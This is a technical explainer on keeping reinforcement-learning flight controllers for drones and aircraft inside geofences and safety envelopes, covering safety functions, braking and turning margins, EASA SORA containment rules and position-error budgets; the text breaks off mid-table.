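# Keeping a Learned Flight Controller Inside Geofences and Safety Limits It Was Not Trained to Respect

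## What a learned flight controller knows about where it may fly

A learned flight controller is a neural network trained by trial and error, usually in simulation, to turn measurements of an aircraft's motion into flight commands. Such controllers can fly very well. Swift, a racing drone presented in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), won several head-to-head races against human champions.

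An operator usually has to keep the aircraft within limits, such as the edge of a test site, a ceiling and a top speed. In a conventional autopilot, an engineer can often enter these limits as settings. A neural network has no such settings unless someone builds them in. Its behaviour depends on the inputs it receives and the rewards used in training, and drawing a boundary on a map after training changes neither of these.

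### Policy, observation and reward

Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. The trained network, called the *policy*, receives an *observation* at each time step, which is a set of numbers or images, and returns an action, here a flight command. A *reward* function scores each step with a number. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, the numerical settings inside the network, to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one flight from a starting state to an end condition. This takes so many trials that Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, call training on the real aircraft impractical or even impossible. Engineers therefore train in a simulator and vary the simulated mass, drag and sensor noise so that the real aircraft's values are likely to fall within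 the simulated ranges.

A concrete case helps. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained a policy with only 2,084 parameters that flies ten different real quadrotors (drones with four rotors), from 32 g to 2.4 kg. Its observation has 22 numbers: position, orientation, velocity, rate of rotation and the previous motor commands. The reward at each step of training was

$$r = 1.5 - \|p\| - 0.2\arccos(1-|q_z|) - \|a_t - a_{t-1}\| - 100\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{terminal}]$$

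Eschmann and colleagues trained a flight controller without any information about property lines, roads or controlled airspace. They first trained 1,000 policies, one for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained the final network to imitate them all. Under the reward used for all 1,000 policies, a drone earned 1.5 points per step for staying aloft and lost points for distance from the target, wrong heading and abrupt motor commands. It lost 100 points if it strayed so far or moved so fast that the simulator ended the episode.

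### What the policy commands

Policies differ in how directly they control the aircraft. RAPTOR's outputs go straight to the four motors. One level up, a policy commands the total thrust and the rates at which the body should rotate, and a small conventional controller works out the rotor thrusts. Professional drone pilots also prefer to fly at this level. A comparable choice for fixed-wing aircraft is to command load factor (lift divided by weight, which a pilot feels as g), roll rate and throttle. Bowers and Thomas's *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* describes neural-network agents that used these commands to fly the XQ-58A jet drone in July 2023. Higher still, a policy may output a velocity or a series of waypoints and leave the flying to an ordinary autopilot.

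The 2022 benchmark compared policies that command velocity, policies that command thrust and body rates, and policies that command each rotor's thrust. Those commanding thrust and body rates did best overall. They transferred to the real drone more robustly than the rotor-level policies and flew more agile manoeuvres than the velocity-level ones. Other command levels also work in practice. *Aerial Gym Simulator* (2025) reports real flights with velocity, acceleration and motor-thrust commands, and the motor-thrust policies held position with an average error of 9 cm.

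The level of the controller's commands determines how hard it is for a later safeguard to check them against a boundary. A few lines of code can check whether a velocity command points towards a fence. A motor command changes the drone's tilt first, then its acceleration, velocity and finally position, so judging whether four motor speeds are acceptable near a fence requires a model of the aircraft.

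### Geofence, safety envelope and training range

A *geofence* is a geographic boundary that the aircraft must not cross. A *safety envelope* is the set of permitted ranges for altitude, speed, attitude (orientation), load factor and similar quantities. Crossing either is a *breach*. An aircraft often has to respect both at once. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) enforced a geofence, g-limits and an altitude floor and ceiling on a modified F-16, though a human pilot flew it and no learned policy was involved.

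The *training range* is the set of states, inputs and conditions the policy encountered during training, regardless of what anyone permits or forbids. In RAPTOR's training, episodes began within 10 arm lengths of the target, at up to 90° of tilt and 1 m/s. They ended if the drone went more than 20 arm lengths from the target (5 m for a drone with 25 cm arms) or exceeded 2 m/s. The range also covers the aircraft itself. The simulated quadrotors could produce between 1.5 and 5 times their weight in thrust.

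If an operator flies such a drone over a fenced field and limits it to 6 m/s and 45° of tilt, the three regions overlap only partly.

| State of the drone | Inside the geofence | Inside the safety envelope | Inside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering 1 m from its target, 20 m beyond the fence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mid-field at 4.5 m/s, with a fixed point to hover at | Yes | Yes | No |
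| Mid-field, 1 m from its target, slow, tilted by 70° | Yes | No | Yes |

Eschmann and colleagues tested something close to the mid-field case. A person accelerated a real quadrotor to 4.5 m/s by hand and switched the policy on in mid-air, and the policy brought the drone to a hover. So a policy can recover from a state outside its training range, but training gives no evidence either way about whether it will. The hover beyond the fence deserves more attention, because the policy is then doing what its training rewarded, in familiar conditions, and will show no sign of difficulty while the breach continues.

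### Why a new fence changes nothing

*Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (2025) gives its policy twelve numbers as input: three orientation angles, three linear velocities, three angular velocities, and the differences Δx, Δy and Δz between the drone's position and the target's. The policy outputs the speed of each rotor.

Suppose a drone must not cross a fence along the line x = 50 m. In flight A, the drone hovers at x = 10 m and receives a target at x = 15 m. In flight B, the drone hovers at x = 48 m and receives a target at x = 53 m. In both flights, Δx is −5 m and the other eleven numbers are the same. The policy computes its commands from these twelve numbers alone, so the commands are the same too. In still air, the two drones then make the same movements, so their observations match throughout. Flight A ends 35 m short of the fence, while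 flight B crosses it and ends 3 m beyond. Shifting the drone and target by the same distance d never changes the observation, because (p + d) − (p_target + d) = p − p_target.

Neither more skill nor a penalty alone helps. Suppose an engineer retrains this policy with a penalty for crossing x = 50 m but leaves the twelve inputs unchanged. The same observation now leads to a penalty in some episodes but not in others, and the policy can learn only one response to it. At best, the drone flies cautiously everywhere. Eschmann and colleagues describe a similar effect for airframes, where a policy without memory, trained on many quadrotors, has to output the command that saves the least capable of them.

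RAPTOR avoids that compromise by having its network carry a running summary of past observations. A simple linear formula recovered the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from this summary with an R² of 0.949 (1 would be perfect). This works because the ratio affects the observations: a weaker drone responds less to the same command. Memory can't reveal a geofence in the same way, because a geofence exerts no force on the drone. A history of relative positions, however long, contains no information about where the geofence is.

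Designers commonly give a policy its position relative to a target because the policy then works anywhere. *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026), *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) all use a position error instead of map coordinates. To make RAPTOR hover where a person switched it on, Eschmann and colleagues only had to offset the observations. That offset also moves RAPTOR's training boundary, which is 20 arm lengths from the target.

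### When position is among the inputs

Adding map coordinates to the observation would make flights A and B distinguishable, but the policy would still behave the same way in both unless something in training made its behaviour depend on the difference.

The 2022 benchmark contains a real example in the vertical direction. Its policy receives ten recent values of its own height, but it receives the path it should follow only as a difference from its current position. Training penalised only one boundary, the ground, by ending the episode at height zero with a reward of −500. If an operator now imposes a ceiling of 20 m, the policy already has the input it needs to respect it. But in training, following a path at 21 m earned no less reward than following the same path at 11 m, and the simulator's equations of motion contain no term for height, so the best command was the same at both heights.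 The network's response may still vary somewhat with height because of chance effects in training, but there is no reason to expect that variation to keep the aircraft below 20 m.

Policies that fly from camera images are mostly in the same position. Different places look different to a camera, but a geofence is only a line on a map, so the camera can't see it. In an extreme example, *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) trains a drone to fly through narrow gaps. Its reinforcement-learning stage replaces the image with 32 points along the edge of the gap, so the rest of the scene could not influence what the policy learned at that stage.

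Policies can learn boundaries when training includes them. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), a simulated F-16 flies down a tunnel. Simulated sensors return the distance to the nearest wall in each direction, and touching a wall resets the episode. *Counter a Drone in a Complex Neighborhood Area by Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a drone a reward of −100 if it violates its geofence while chasing another drone. Both studies use simulation, and both depend on the designer having the boundary in mind before training starts. A range sensor can measure the distance to a wall, but software has to calculate the distance to a geofence from the aircraft's estimated position.

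### Why the limit arrives after training

Sometimes the boundary is not set until just before take-off. In *VLN on the Fly*, Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) built an indoor drone that flies to objects a person names in ordinary language, and used RAPTOR to fly it. The drone may fly only inside a box centred on its take-off point, so the box's coordinates change whenever that point does. The team ran RAPTOR on their own airframe without retraining it. Another research group, Eschmann and colleagues, had published the policy for exactly this use and could not have known which room it would fly in.

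On larger aircraft, the same problem arises from how the work is organised. Test ranges and airspace permissions change between flights, and a policy may move to a host aircraft with different limits. Search notes that sensors vary between versions of the same fighter, and that future missions may call for different commands from those used so far. The software and the airframe may also come from different companies. In the US programme for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters, RTX Collins provides mission software for a General Atomics airframe and Shield AI for an Anduril one, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* adds that this mission software is separate from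 the software responsible for flight autonomy. However much of the mission software is learned, its developers need not be the people who set the airframe's limits. On the XQ-58A, where the agents were neural networks, separate programmes developed the agents and the aircraft.

Retraining for each new limit is possible, and for a small drone it takes little computing. RAPTOR's whole training took about 36 hours on one laptop. Testing takes more work. Search describes how teams preparing learned agents for a research F-16 tested them in software simulation and then in simulation with the real hardware before any live flight. One team reached live flight in six months, which was quick for the programme. Retraining changes the controller's weights, which puts at least some of the evidence from earlier tests in doubt.

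### Inputs, weights and outputs

An engineer who has to impose a limit on an existing policy can act on its inputs, its weights or its outputs.

Tayar and colleagues filter the inputs and leave the policy unchanged. Their software rejects any proposed goal outside the box before a planner turns the goal into a path for RAPTOR. But the check applies only to the goal, not to the aircraft's position. Over 15 flights, the drone strayed from its planned path by 33 cm on average, which can carry it over the edge if the path runs close. The distance to the fence could also be added as an input, but as the example of height shows, a new input does nothing useful until training attaches a consequence to it.

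Changing the weights requires further training, with the limit in the reward or a safeguard active in the simulator while the policy learns. Acting on the outputs leaves the policy unchanged. This approach, called run-time assurance, monitors an untrusted controller in operation and overrides or corrects its commands before a breach. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that such a mechanism works without reference to the controller's internal structure, so engineers need not verify the mechanism again each time the controller changes. That makes it attractive when the policy and aircraft come from different suppliers, but it still needs a boundary the aircraft can stay within and a trustworthy estimate of the aircraft's position.

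The sections follow the order of the work: setting the boundary and measuring position, probing the policy outside its training range, safeguarding its outputs, changing its inputs and weights, and running the tests an aircraft must pass before it may fly.

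## Setting a boundary the aircraft can physically keep

To guard a fence, software evaluates a *safety function* h at every time step from the aircraft's state (its position, velocity, orientation and similar quantities). The value of h is zero or positive while the aircraft is within the limit and negative once it is past it. For the fence along x = 50 m, h = 50 − x is enough. A drone hovering at x = 48 m has h = 2, and flight B, which came to rest 3 m past the fence, ended with h = −3.

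### From a line on a map to a safety function

A wall at any angle works the same way. Pick a point w on the wall and a vector n of length 1 that points into the permitted side. For a drone at position p,

$$h(p) = n \cdot (p - w)$$

is the *signed distance* to the wall, in metres to spare if positive and metres of trespass if negative. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, use signed distances of this kind to fence in a simulated aeroplane.

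In a rectangular field, the drone has to be on the right side of all four edges, so the field's safety function is the smallest of the four signed distances. A floor and a ceiling add two more terms, z − z_min and z_max − z, and a speed limit adds v_max − v. In general,

$$h = \min(h_1, h_2, \dots, h_k).$$

A drone 12 m from the nearest edge, 8 m below the ceiling and 25 m above the floor has h = 8, the smallest of the three distances. The sign of h always shows correctly whether the drone is within all its limits, but the size of h means little when the terms have different units. Software that also uses the size has to scale each term first.

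Taking the smallest value fails in an L-shaped field. The two edges at the inner corner, extended as straight lines, cut across the field, so the minimum would rule out the parts of the field beyond them. Software can instead measure the distance to the nearest actual edge and work out separately whether the drone is inside. It can also cover the L with two overlapping rectangles and take the larger of their two values, because the drone only needs to be inside one of them.

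### Why position is not enough

Suppose two drones are both 10 m inside a fence. One hovers, and the other flies straight at the fence at 15 m/s. Signed distance gives h = 10 for both. If the moving drone can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 m to stop. It is still inside the fence, but no command can keep it there. Even if it brakes fully now, it will cross the fence at about 11 m/s and stop 12.5 m beyond it.

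An aeroplane's commands affect its position as indirectly as a drone's motor commands do. In the model that Molnar and colleagues use, roll rate changes the bank angle, the bank angle changes the heading, and the path bends away from the fence only after the heading changes.

For the drone, a better safety function subtracts the braking distance:

$$h_{\text{stop}} = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here d is the distance to the fence, v the speed towards it and a the braking the drone can achieve. For the hovering drone h_stop is still 10, but for the moving one it is −12.5. Under full braking, d and the braking distance v²/2a both shrink at rate v, so h_stop, the difference between them, stays constant. A drone that starts with h_stop at zero or above can therefore keep it there until it stops, and then hover.

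The states with h_stop ≥ 0 form a *control-invariant set*. Singletary and colleagues define this as a set for which at least one feedback controller keeps every flight that starts in the set inside it for all time. The learned policy may not act as that controller would, so a safeguard still has to issue the braking command in time. They also point out that the permitted region itself may not be control invariant, in which case an engineer has to find a smaller set inside it that is.

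Real aircraft have a maximum thrust and bank angle, and the width of a safe margin depends mostly on these limits. Molnar and colleagues prove that their simulated aircraft stays inside its fence, but the proof assumes no limit on the size of its commands. They tuned their controllers to keep the commands reasonable in simulation, and they acknowledge that clipping the commands to a maximum would lose the formal guarantee.

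### The margin for a drone

Take a drone flying at 15 m/s towards a fence, with 5 m/s² of assured braking and a position estimate that may be wrong by 3 m. Between the moment the drone reaches the point where it should brake and the moment it actually slows down, 0.3 s pass. In that time the sensors measure, the software decides and the drone tilts backwards. If the drone also gains speed at a rate a_out during the delay τ, the margin it needs is

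$$m = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{out}}\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a_{\text{out}}\tau)^2}{2a} + \varepsilon$$

where ε is the position error.

| Contribution | Steady speed during the delay | Accelerating outward at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in the delay | 4.5 m | 4.7 m |
| Braking distance | 22.5 m | 27.2 m |
| Position error | 3 m | 3 m |
| Total | 30 m | about 35 m |

The right-hand column is safer to plan with, since a policy that ignores the fence may be accelerating towards it when the safeguard activates. Even 5 m/s² may be too low, because a drone whose thrust is twice its weight can accelerate sideways at up to 17 m/s² without losing height. At that acceleration, the margin grows to about 49 m. A cautious margin is based on the strongest outward acceleration the policy can command and the weakest braking the aircraft will deliver, for instance with a heavy load, a low battery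 and a tailwind.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives a simpler calculation in its guidance for drone operators, *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). A multirotor's minimum stopping distance is V²/(2g tan θ), where V is its speed and θ is its tilt while braking. The formula is for drones with thrust of at least twice their weight, tilted by no more than 45°. EASA's worked example for a drone at 10 m/s totals 22.1 m: 3 m for satellite positioning, 3 m for imprecise position-holding, 1 m for map error, 10 m for one second of human reaction and 5.1 m for braking.

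At 15 m/s the same formula gives 11.5 m for braking, about half the 22.5 m above. The difference comes entirely from the tilt, because braking at 45° slows the aircraft at 9.8 m/s², while 5 m/s² corresponds to a tilt of about 27°. EASA offers its figures as illustrations and lets operators substitute measured values, including a shorter reaction time for an automatic geofence. For a learned policy, it makes sense to measure the braking distance starting from the fast, tilted flight the policy produces.

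Vertical limits need margins too, and the floor and ceiling need different ones. Gravity slows a climbing drone, so one that cuts its thrust at 5 m/s rises only about 1.3 m more. To stop a descent, a drone needs thrust greater than its weight. With thrust of 1.5 times its weight, the lowest in the range Eschmann and colleagues trained on, a drone descending at 5 m/s needs at least 2.5 m to stop, plus the distance it falls during the delay.

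### The margin for an aeroplane

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn away. In a level turn at airspeed V and bank angle φ, the turn radius is

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\varphi}.$$

At 25 m/s and 45° of bank, the turn radius R is about 64 m. An aircraft flying straight at a fence moves one radius closer before its path runs parallel to the fence. If it takes 1 s to react and roll into the turn, it covers another 25 m, and with 3 m of position error it needs a margin of about 92 m.

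Gentler turns need much more room. At 25 m/s and 30° of bank, the turn radius is 110 m. EASA also uses 30° in its example of an aircraft flying at 30 m/s, and gets 195.9 m including reaction time and position errors.

Wind changes the result because the aircraft turns relative to moving air. A quarter turn at 25 m/s and 45° of bank takes about 4 s. Including the 1 s of reaction time, a 10 m/s wind towards the fence carries the aircraft about 50 m further in 5 s, for a total of about 142 m. At the end of the quarter turn, the nose is parallel to the fence, but the aircraft is still drifting towards it at 10 m/s. It has to turn another 24° before it stops getting closer, which adds about 5 m.

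EASA's formulas for this distance contain no wind term. If the 30 m/s in its example is an airspeed, a 10 m/s tailwind would carry the aircraft about 93 m beyond the calculated 195.9 m by the end of a quarter turn. An operator who uses the formula at a windy site could therefore set the margin much too narrow.

### Room to turn and keep turning

A drone can stay inside the fence by stopping and hovering for as long as its battery lasts, but an aeroplane must keep moving, so turning away from one fence sends it towards another. To stay inside indefinitely, it needs a path it can repeat. The simplest is a *loiter*, a circle flown over and over.

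In still air, the aircraft above needs a region that can hold a circle of 64 m radius, with some allowance for error. In a 10 m/s wind, a circle flown at constant bank drifts 160 m during each 16 s lap. To keep the circle fixed over the ground, the aircraft has to bank hardest where the wind is directly behind it and its ground speed is 35 m/s. With bank limited to 45°, the smallest such circle has a radius of 35²/9.81, or about 125 m, which is nearly double the still-air radius.

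Narrow regions can therefore be impossible to stay in. An aircraft flying at 25 m/s with a bank limit of 45° needs 127 m of width to reverse direction. If it flies along the middle of a strip 100 m wide and 1 km long, it will leave the strip within a minute whatever anyone commands, even when it is still 50 m from each side and far from the end. At that speed and bank limit, the strip's control-invariant set is empty.

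Flying slower makes the turn much tighter, because the radius grows with the square of speed. At 15 m/s, a reversal takes only 46 m. The lower limit is the stall speed, below which the wing no longer produces enough lift. EASA considers operating speeds below 1.25 times the stall speed unrealistic for fixed-wing aircraft. A level turn at 45° of bank raises the stall speed by 19%, so an aircraft flying at exactly 1.25 times its normal stall speed would be only about 5% above the raised stall speed during the turn.

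Corners need more clearance than a single wall. Suppose the aircraft flies into a right-angled corner, heading at 45° to both walls. Turning away from either wall alone needs only 0.29R, or 19 m, but it turns the aircraft towards the other wall, and clearing that one takes 1.71R, or 109 m. With the reaction time and position error included, the aircraft needs about 129 m, compared with 92 m for a single wall met head-on. The factor rises as the corner gets sharper, reaching 1.87 at 60°. The aircraft may also have to roll out of a bank in the wrong direction first, which takes longer than rolling from level.

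The corner also shows a limitation of taking the smallest safety function. Even if the turning margin for each wall is correct, the combined set may not be control invariant, because the manoeuvre that avoids one wall can take the aircraft into the other. The minimum combines the limits correctly, but an engineer still has to work out whether the aircraft can respect them all at once, and that requires analysing the region as a whole.

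Singletary and colleagues do this with a simulated escape. They start with a small set of states already known to be safe, and a backup controller that keeps the aircraft in that set. For an aeroplane the set could be a loiter well inside the region. From the current state x, the software predicts the flight under the backup controller for T seconds and computes

$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{ h_b\big(x(T)\big),\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} h\big(x(t)\big) \right\}.$$

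Here x(t) is the predicted state after t seconds, h is the safety function of the fence and other limits, and h_b is zero or positive inside the known safe set. If h_I is zero or positive, the escape stays within every limit and ends in the loiter. The states where h_I is zero or positive form a control-invariant set. A corner needs no special formula, because h_I is negative if the predicted turn crosses the second wall.

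The result depends on how accurately the model predicts the escape. An aircraft that rolls more slowly than its model, or meets more wind than the model includes, can cross the fence on an escape that looked safe. The method also finds only the states from which this particular backup controller can save the aircraft. If the controller always turns left, the method excludes states from which only a right turn would work. A calculation could in principle cover every possible manoeuvre, but the computation it needs grows so quickly with the number of state variables that Singletary and colleagues rule it out for complex aircraft.

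### The nested volumes of SORA

Operators in Europe encounter these margins in the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a ten-step procedure for showing that a drone flight is acceptably safe. EASA adapted its current edition from version 2.5 of a text by the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems. SORA divides the space around a flight into nested regions.

| Region | What happens there |
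|---|---|
| Flight geography | Normal flight |
| Contingency volume, around the flight geography | An abnormal situation, in which the drone must return or land safely |
| Ground risk buffer, the ground around the contingency volume | The drone has left its permitted volume and should come down here |
| Adjacent ground area | Where a drone that flies away might crash |

The flight geography and the contingency volume together make up the *operational volume*, whose outer edge corresponds to the geofence. The 30 m and 92 m margins are therefore widths for the contingency volume. A drone that starts braking as it leaves the flight geography should stop before the edge of the operational volume. If it crosses that edge, EASA treats the operation as out of control and expects emergency procedures to end the flight.

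An operator who can choose the site freely starts with the flight geography and adds the outer regions. If the site is fixed, EASA recommends working inward from its edge, subtracting first the buffer and then the contingency volume. EASA's example multirotor flies at up to 10 m/s and 100 m above ground, with a contingency width of 22.1 m. The simple 1:1 rule makes the buffer about as wide as the operational volume is high, or 113.9 m. On a closed field of 400 by 300 m, this leaves a strip of 128 by 28 m to fly in. EASA also lets multirotor operators calculate how far a falling drone would travel, which reduces the buffer to 48.8 m and leaves an area of 258 by 158 m.

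For aeroplanes, the buffer depends heavily on how the safeguard ends the flight. In EASA's example, the aircraft flies at 30 m/s in an operational volume about 150 m high. If the safeguard only cuts the power and the aircraft glides 20 m forward for every metre of height lost, the buffer has to be 2,990 m wide. If the safeguard also locks the control surfaces so that the aircraft cannot glide, 151 m is enough.

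### How reliable the containment must be

SORA also sets a low, medium or high level of *containment*, meaning how reliably the equipment and procedures must keep the drone inside the operational volume and the buffer. The level depends on the drone's size, how many people are nearby and the operation's SAIL, a score from I to VI. Riskier operations have a higher SAIL and require more evidence that the drone will stay under control. "Nearby" means within the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at full speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. Crowds within 1 km count separately.

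A low SAIL can lead to a stricter containment level. In EASA's example, a 2.5 m drone with a SAIL of III needs low containment when it flies near suburbs where buildings would shelter most people. With a SAIL of II and between 5,000 and 50,000 people per square kilometre nearby, the same drone would need medium containment. A lower SAIL means there is less evidence that the drone will stay under control, so the barrier around it has to be stronger. This applies to someone testing an unproven policy over an empty field next to a town.

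CAA's *COR*, the Civil Aviation Authority's containment text from before its latest revision, defines the UK's own containment levels. At the low and medium levels, either no probable single failure may take the drone out of the operational volume, or the chance of leaving it must be below 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. At the high level, the limit is 1 in 10,000. At every level, crossing the edge of the operational volume must immediately trigger the end of the flight. Medium and high containment also require that no single failure, probable or not, may take the drone beyond the buffer, and that any software whose errors could directly do so must meet a standard the CAA accepts.

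This software rule applies to a learned policy because the policy can fly the drone out of the buffer to reach a target beyond the fence, even when no part has broken. If nothing else keeps the drone inside, the network itself would have to meet the standard. The CAA accepts several other means of keeping the drone within the buffer, including a tether and an independent flight termination system that acts when the drone leaves the operational volume. With such a system in place, an error in the policy alone no longer takes the drone past the buffer.

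The revision, the CAA's *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026), took effect on 1 October 2026 and amends the containment annex, among other parts. Its numerical targets, as reported in sUAS News' *Navigating UK SORA* (2026), are a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the buffer per flight hour, or less than 1 in 1,000,000 for higher-risk operations. The earlier figures counted exits from the operational volume, whose boundary is further in, so the two sets can't be compared directly. According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*, operators now only need to declare that they meet the low level, but for the medium level they agree the method of proof with the CAA beforehand. A rate of 1 in 1,000,000 hours is far too low to demonstrate by flying a single drone until it fails.

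### Fences that move during flight

Some boundaries change during flight, for instance when a helicopter needs the airspace or a drone has to stay near a moving ship. Molnar and colleagues handle this by letting h depend on time as well as state, so the controller accounts for how fast the fence is approaching. For the drone at 15 m/s, a fence moving inwards at 5 m/s raises the closing speed to 20 m/s. The drone then has to brake and back away at the fence's speed, which increases the margin it needs from 30 m to 49 m.

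A sudden change to the fence is harder to handle because the guarantee in Molnar and colleagues' work requires h to vary smoothly with time and the aircraft to start inside the safe set. If an operator moves the fence 20 m inward when a drone flying toward it has just enough room to stop at the old line, the drone will end up 20 m outside the new one even if it brakes as hard as it can. Software can avoid this by adopting a new fence only once it has checked that the aircraft can comply from its current state. Until then, the old fence stays in force while the aircraft moves to a place from which it can comply.

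An aircraft needs time to leave an area that is closing, which sets a minimum notice period for the closure. If the 25 m/s aeroplane is 500 m inside the area and flying deeper into it, it needs about 30 s to react, turn round and leave in still air, and about 50 s against a 10 m/s wind. The new shape also needs its own check that the aircraft can loiter and turn corners inside it, since a small cut can split a wide region into two that are too narrow.

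### The cost of margins that are too wide

Adding up worst cases is safe, but the resulting margin can take up most of the site. On a field of 200 by 100 m, a fixed 30 m margin on every side leaves 28% of the area, and a 35 m margin leaves less than 20%. A safety function that uses velocity recovers most of the lost area, because the drone needs the full margin only when it flies fast and straight at the fence. At 5 m/s, it needs 7 m if its speed stays constant during the delay, which leaves 80% of the field. When flying along the fence at 15 m/s, it needs about 3.5 m, even if the policy starts accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² just before the safeguard acts.

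Wide margins also cause unnecessary interventions. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a six-rotor drone whose safeguard cuts the motors and opens a parachute. This cannot be undone, so each false alarm ends the flight. They note that a very conservative safeguard will be safe but will intervene too often, while a more permissive one may let the aircraft out. Their safeguard chooses when to intervene based on the drone's velocity, the direction and distance to the nearest part of the fence, and the wind. They set the balance with one number, the penalty for intervening, relative to a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted region.

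If the safeguard only brakes the drone to a hover, a false alarm wastes a few seconds, so the operator can set a cautious margin. But if the safeguard ends the flight, each metre of unnecessary margin makes it more likely that a drone comes down when it was in no danger of leaving the geofence.

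## Measuring position well enough to enforce the boundary

The 30 m margin for a drone flying toward a fence at 15 m/s includes 3 m for position error. If the error grows to 10 m without being detected, the drone can stop 7 m beyond the fence while the computed signed distance still shows it 3 m inside.

The monitor, the software that evaluates the safety function, needs the drone's *global position*, meaning its location in the same coordinates as the fence, because the signed distance is meaningless otherwise. The policy may fly well without global position, so the operator can't assume that the aircraft already has it.

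### Policies that fly without global position

Racing drones have flown fast both with and without an explicit position estimate. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned policy that turns camera images almost directly into motor commands. A first network marks which pixels belong to racing gates, and the policy receives this mask, the drone's rotation rates, its propeller speeds and a list of gate locations, but not the drone's position. The drone reached 21 m/s. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) keeps estimation and control separate. Its software estimates the drone's position from a single camera, inertial sensors (which measure acceleration and rotation) and a map of the gates, and a small network turns the result into motor commands. The drone flew at up to 100 km/h and beat three human world champions at a competition that banned external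 positioning.

These flights took place indoors, so the building set the boundary. The competition was held in a hall of 100 by 30 m, and Verraest and colleagues flew their smaller tracks in a test space of 8 by 8 m. In SkyDreamer's simulator, an episode ended early only if the drone hit a gate or the ground, so crossing any other boundary had no consequence during training.

Other camera policies fly in laboratories where external equipment measures the drone's position. *Dream to Fly* (2025) reports real flights at up to 9 m/s in which the policy received computer-rendered images. Rendering the drone's view requires its position, and Verraest and colleagues note that three earlier camera policies relied on motion capture, a set of fixed cameras that track the drone, to get it. Motion capture also provides the position measurements a fence monitor needs, but it isn't available in an open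 field.

A monitor could in principle use the policy's own position estimate. SkyDreamer includes a decoder that recovers position from the network's internal state, with a typical spread of 10–15 cm in simulated flights of about 22 s. An engineer who surveyed the gates could convert that position into map coordinates. But the estimate depends on seeing gates, and any error in it would affect both the policy and the monitor. On one real flight, the decoded position never passed the value that marks a gate as cleared, and the flight had to end early. The team also had to cover part of the room because the first network kept mistaking it for a gate. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulation predicted lap times well but crashes less well, because their simulator left out errors in vision-based position estimation.

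### The error budget

Outdoors, global position usually comes from satellite navigation systems such as GPS. A receiver calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The error is often a few metres, but buildings can make it much larger by blocking or reflecting the signals.

The margin has to cover rare position errors as well as typical ones. Suppose the error towards the fence follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 m. It then exceeds 3 m in about 2% of measurements. A bound that fails only once in a million measurements has to be 7.1 m, which raises the 30 m margin to about 34 m. Aviation engineers call such a bound a protection level, and *integrity* is the trust an operator can place in it. Reflected signals and satellite faults cause large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts, so a sound protection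 level has to account for them separately.

Antenna placement also affects accuracy. Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, moved a monitor's antennas from a lower tray to the top of a drone, where they had a clear view of the sky. They report that position error fell by about 500% and altitude error by 200%. Since an error cannot fall by more than 100%, they presumably mean that the original errors were several times larger than the new ones.

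Timing also adds errors. A receiver that updates five times a second leaves gaps of 0.2 s, in which a drone at 15 m/s covers 3 m. Software can project the last position forward using the measured velocity, but it needs the correct age of the measurement. Velocity errors also affect the braking distance. A drone flying 0.5 m/s faster than its estimate needs another 1.7 m to stop, including the distance covered during the 0.3 s delay.

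Inertial sensors update much faster than satellite receivers, but their errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. Hard manoeuvres can make this worse. The accelerometers on the MonoRace drone regularly reached the top of their measuring range, and the software had to rely on a model of the drone instead. Cameras can track motion against the scene, but their small errors also add up unless the drone recognises a landmark whose position it has on a map. This growing error is called *drift*. SBG Systems, which makes inertial navigation systems, notes in its *Guide to interpret a GNSS-denied evaluation* that manufacturers often express drift as a percentage of distance travelled, and warns against trusting a single impressive figure.

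Even a perfect position measurement can be in a different coordinate system from the geofence. Older British latitudes and longitudes differ from those used by GPS by about 100 m. A box centred on the take-off point, like the one Tayar and colleagues used indoors, avoids this problem but depends on measuring the drone's heading correctly at take-off. A 2° heading error rotates the box and moves a corner 200 m away by 7 m.

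Altitude can be measured from several zero points, including the take-off point, the ground below, sea level and the smooth ellipsoid that satellite navigation uses. In southern England, height above the ellipsoid is about 45 m greater than height above sea level, so confusing the two would make a 20 m ceiling useless. A barometer's altitude reading drifts with the weather, by about 8 m for each hectopascal of pressure change.

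| Source of error | Assumed size | Extra margin at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position, bound raised to one failure in a million | 7.1 m instead of 3 m | 4.1 m |
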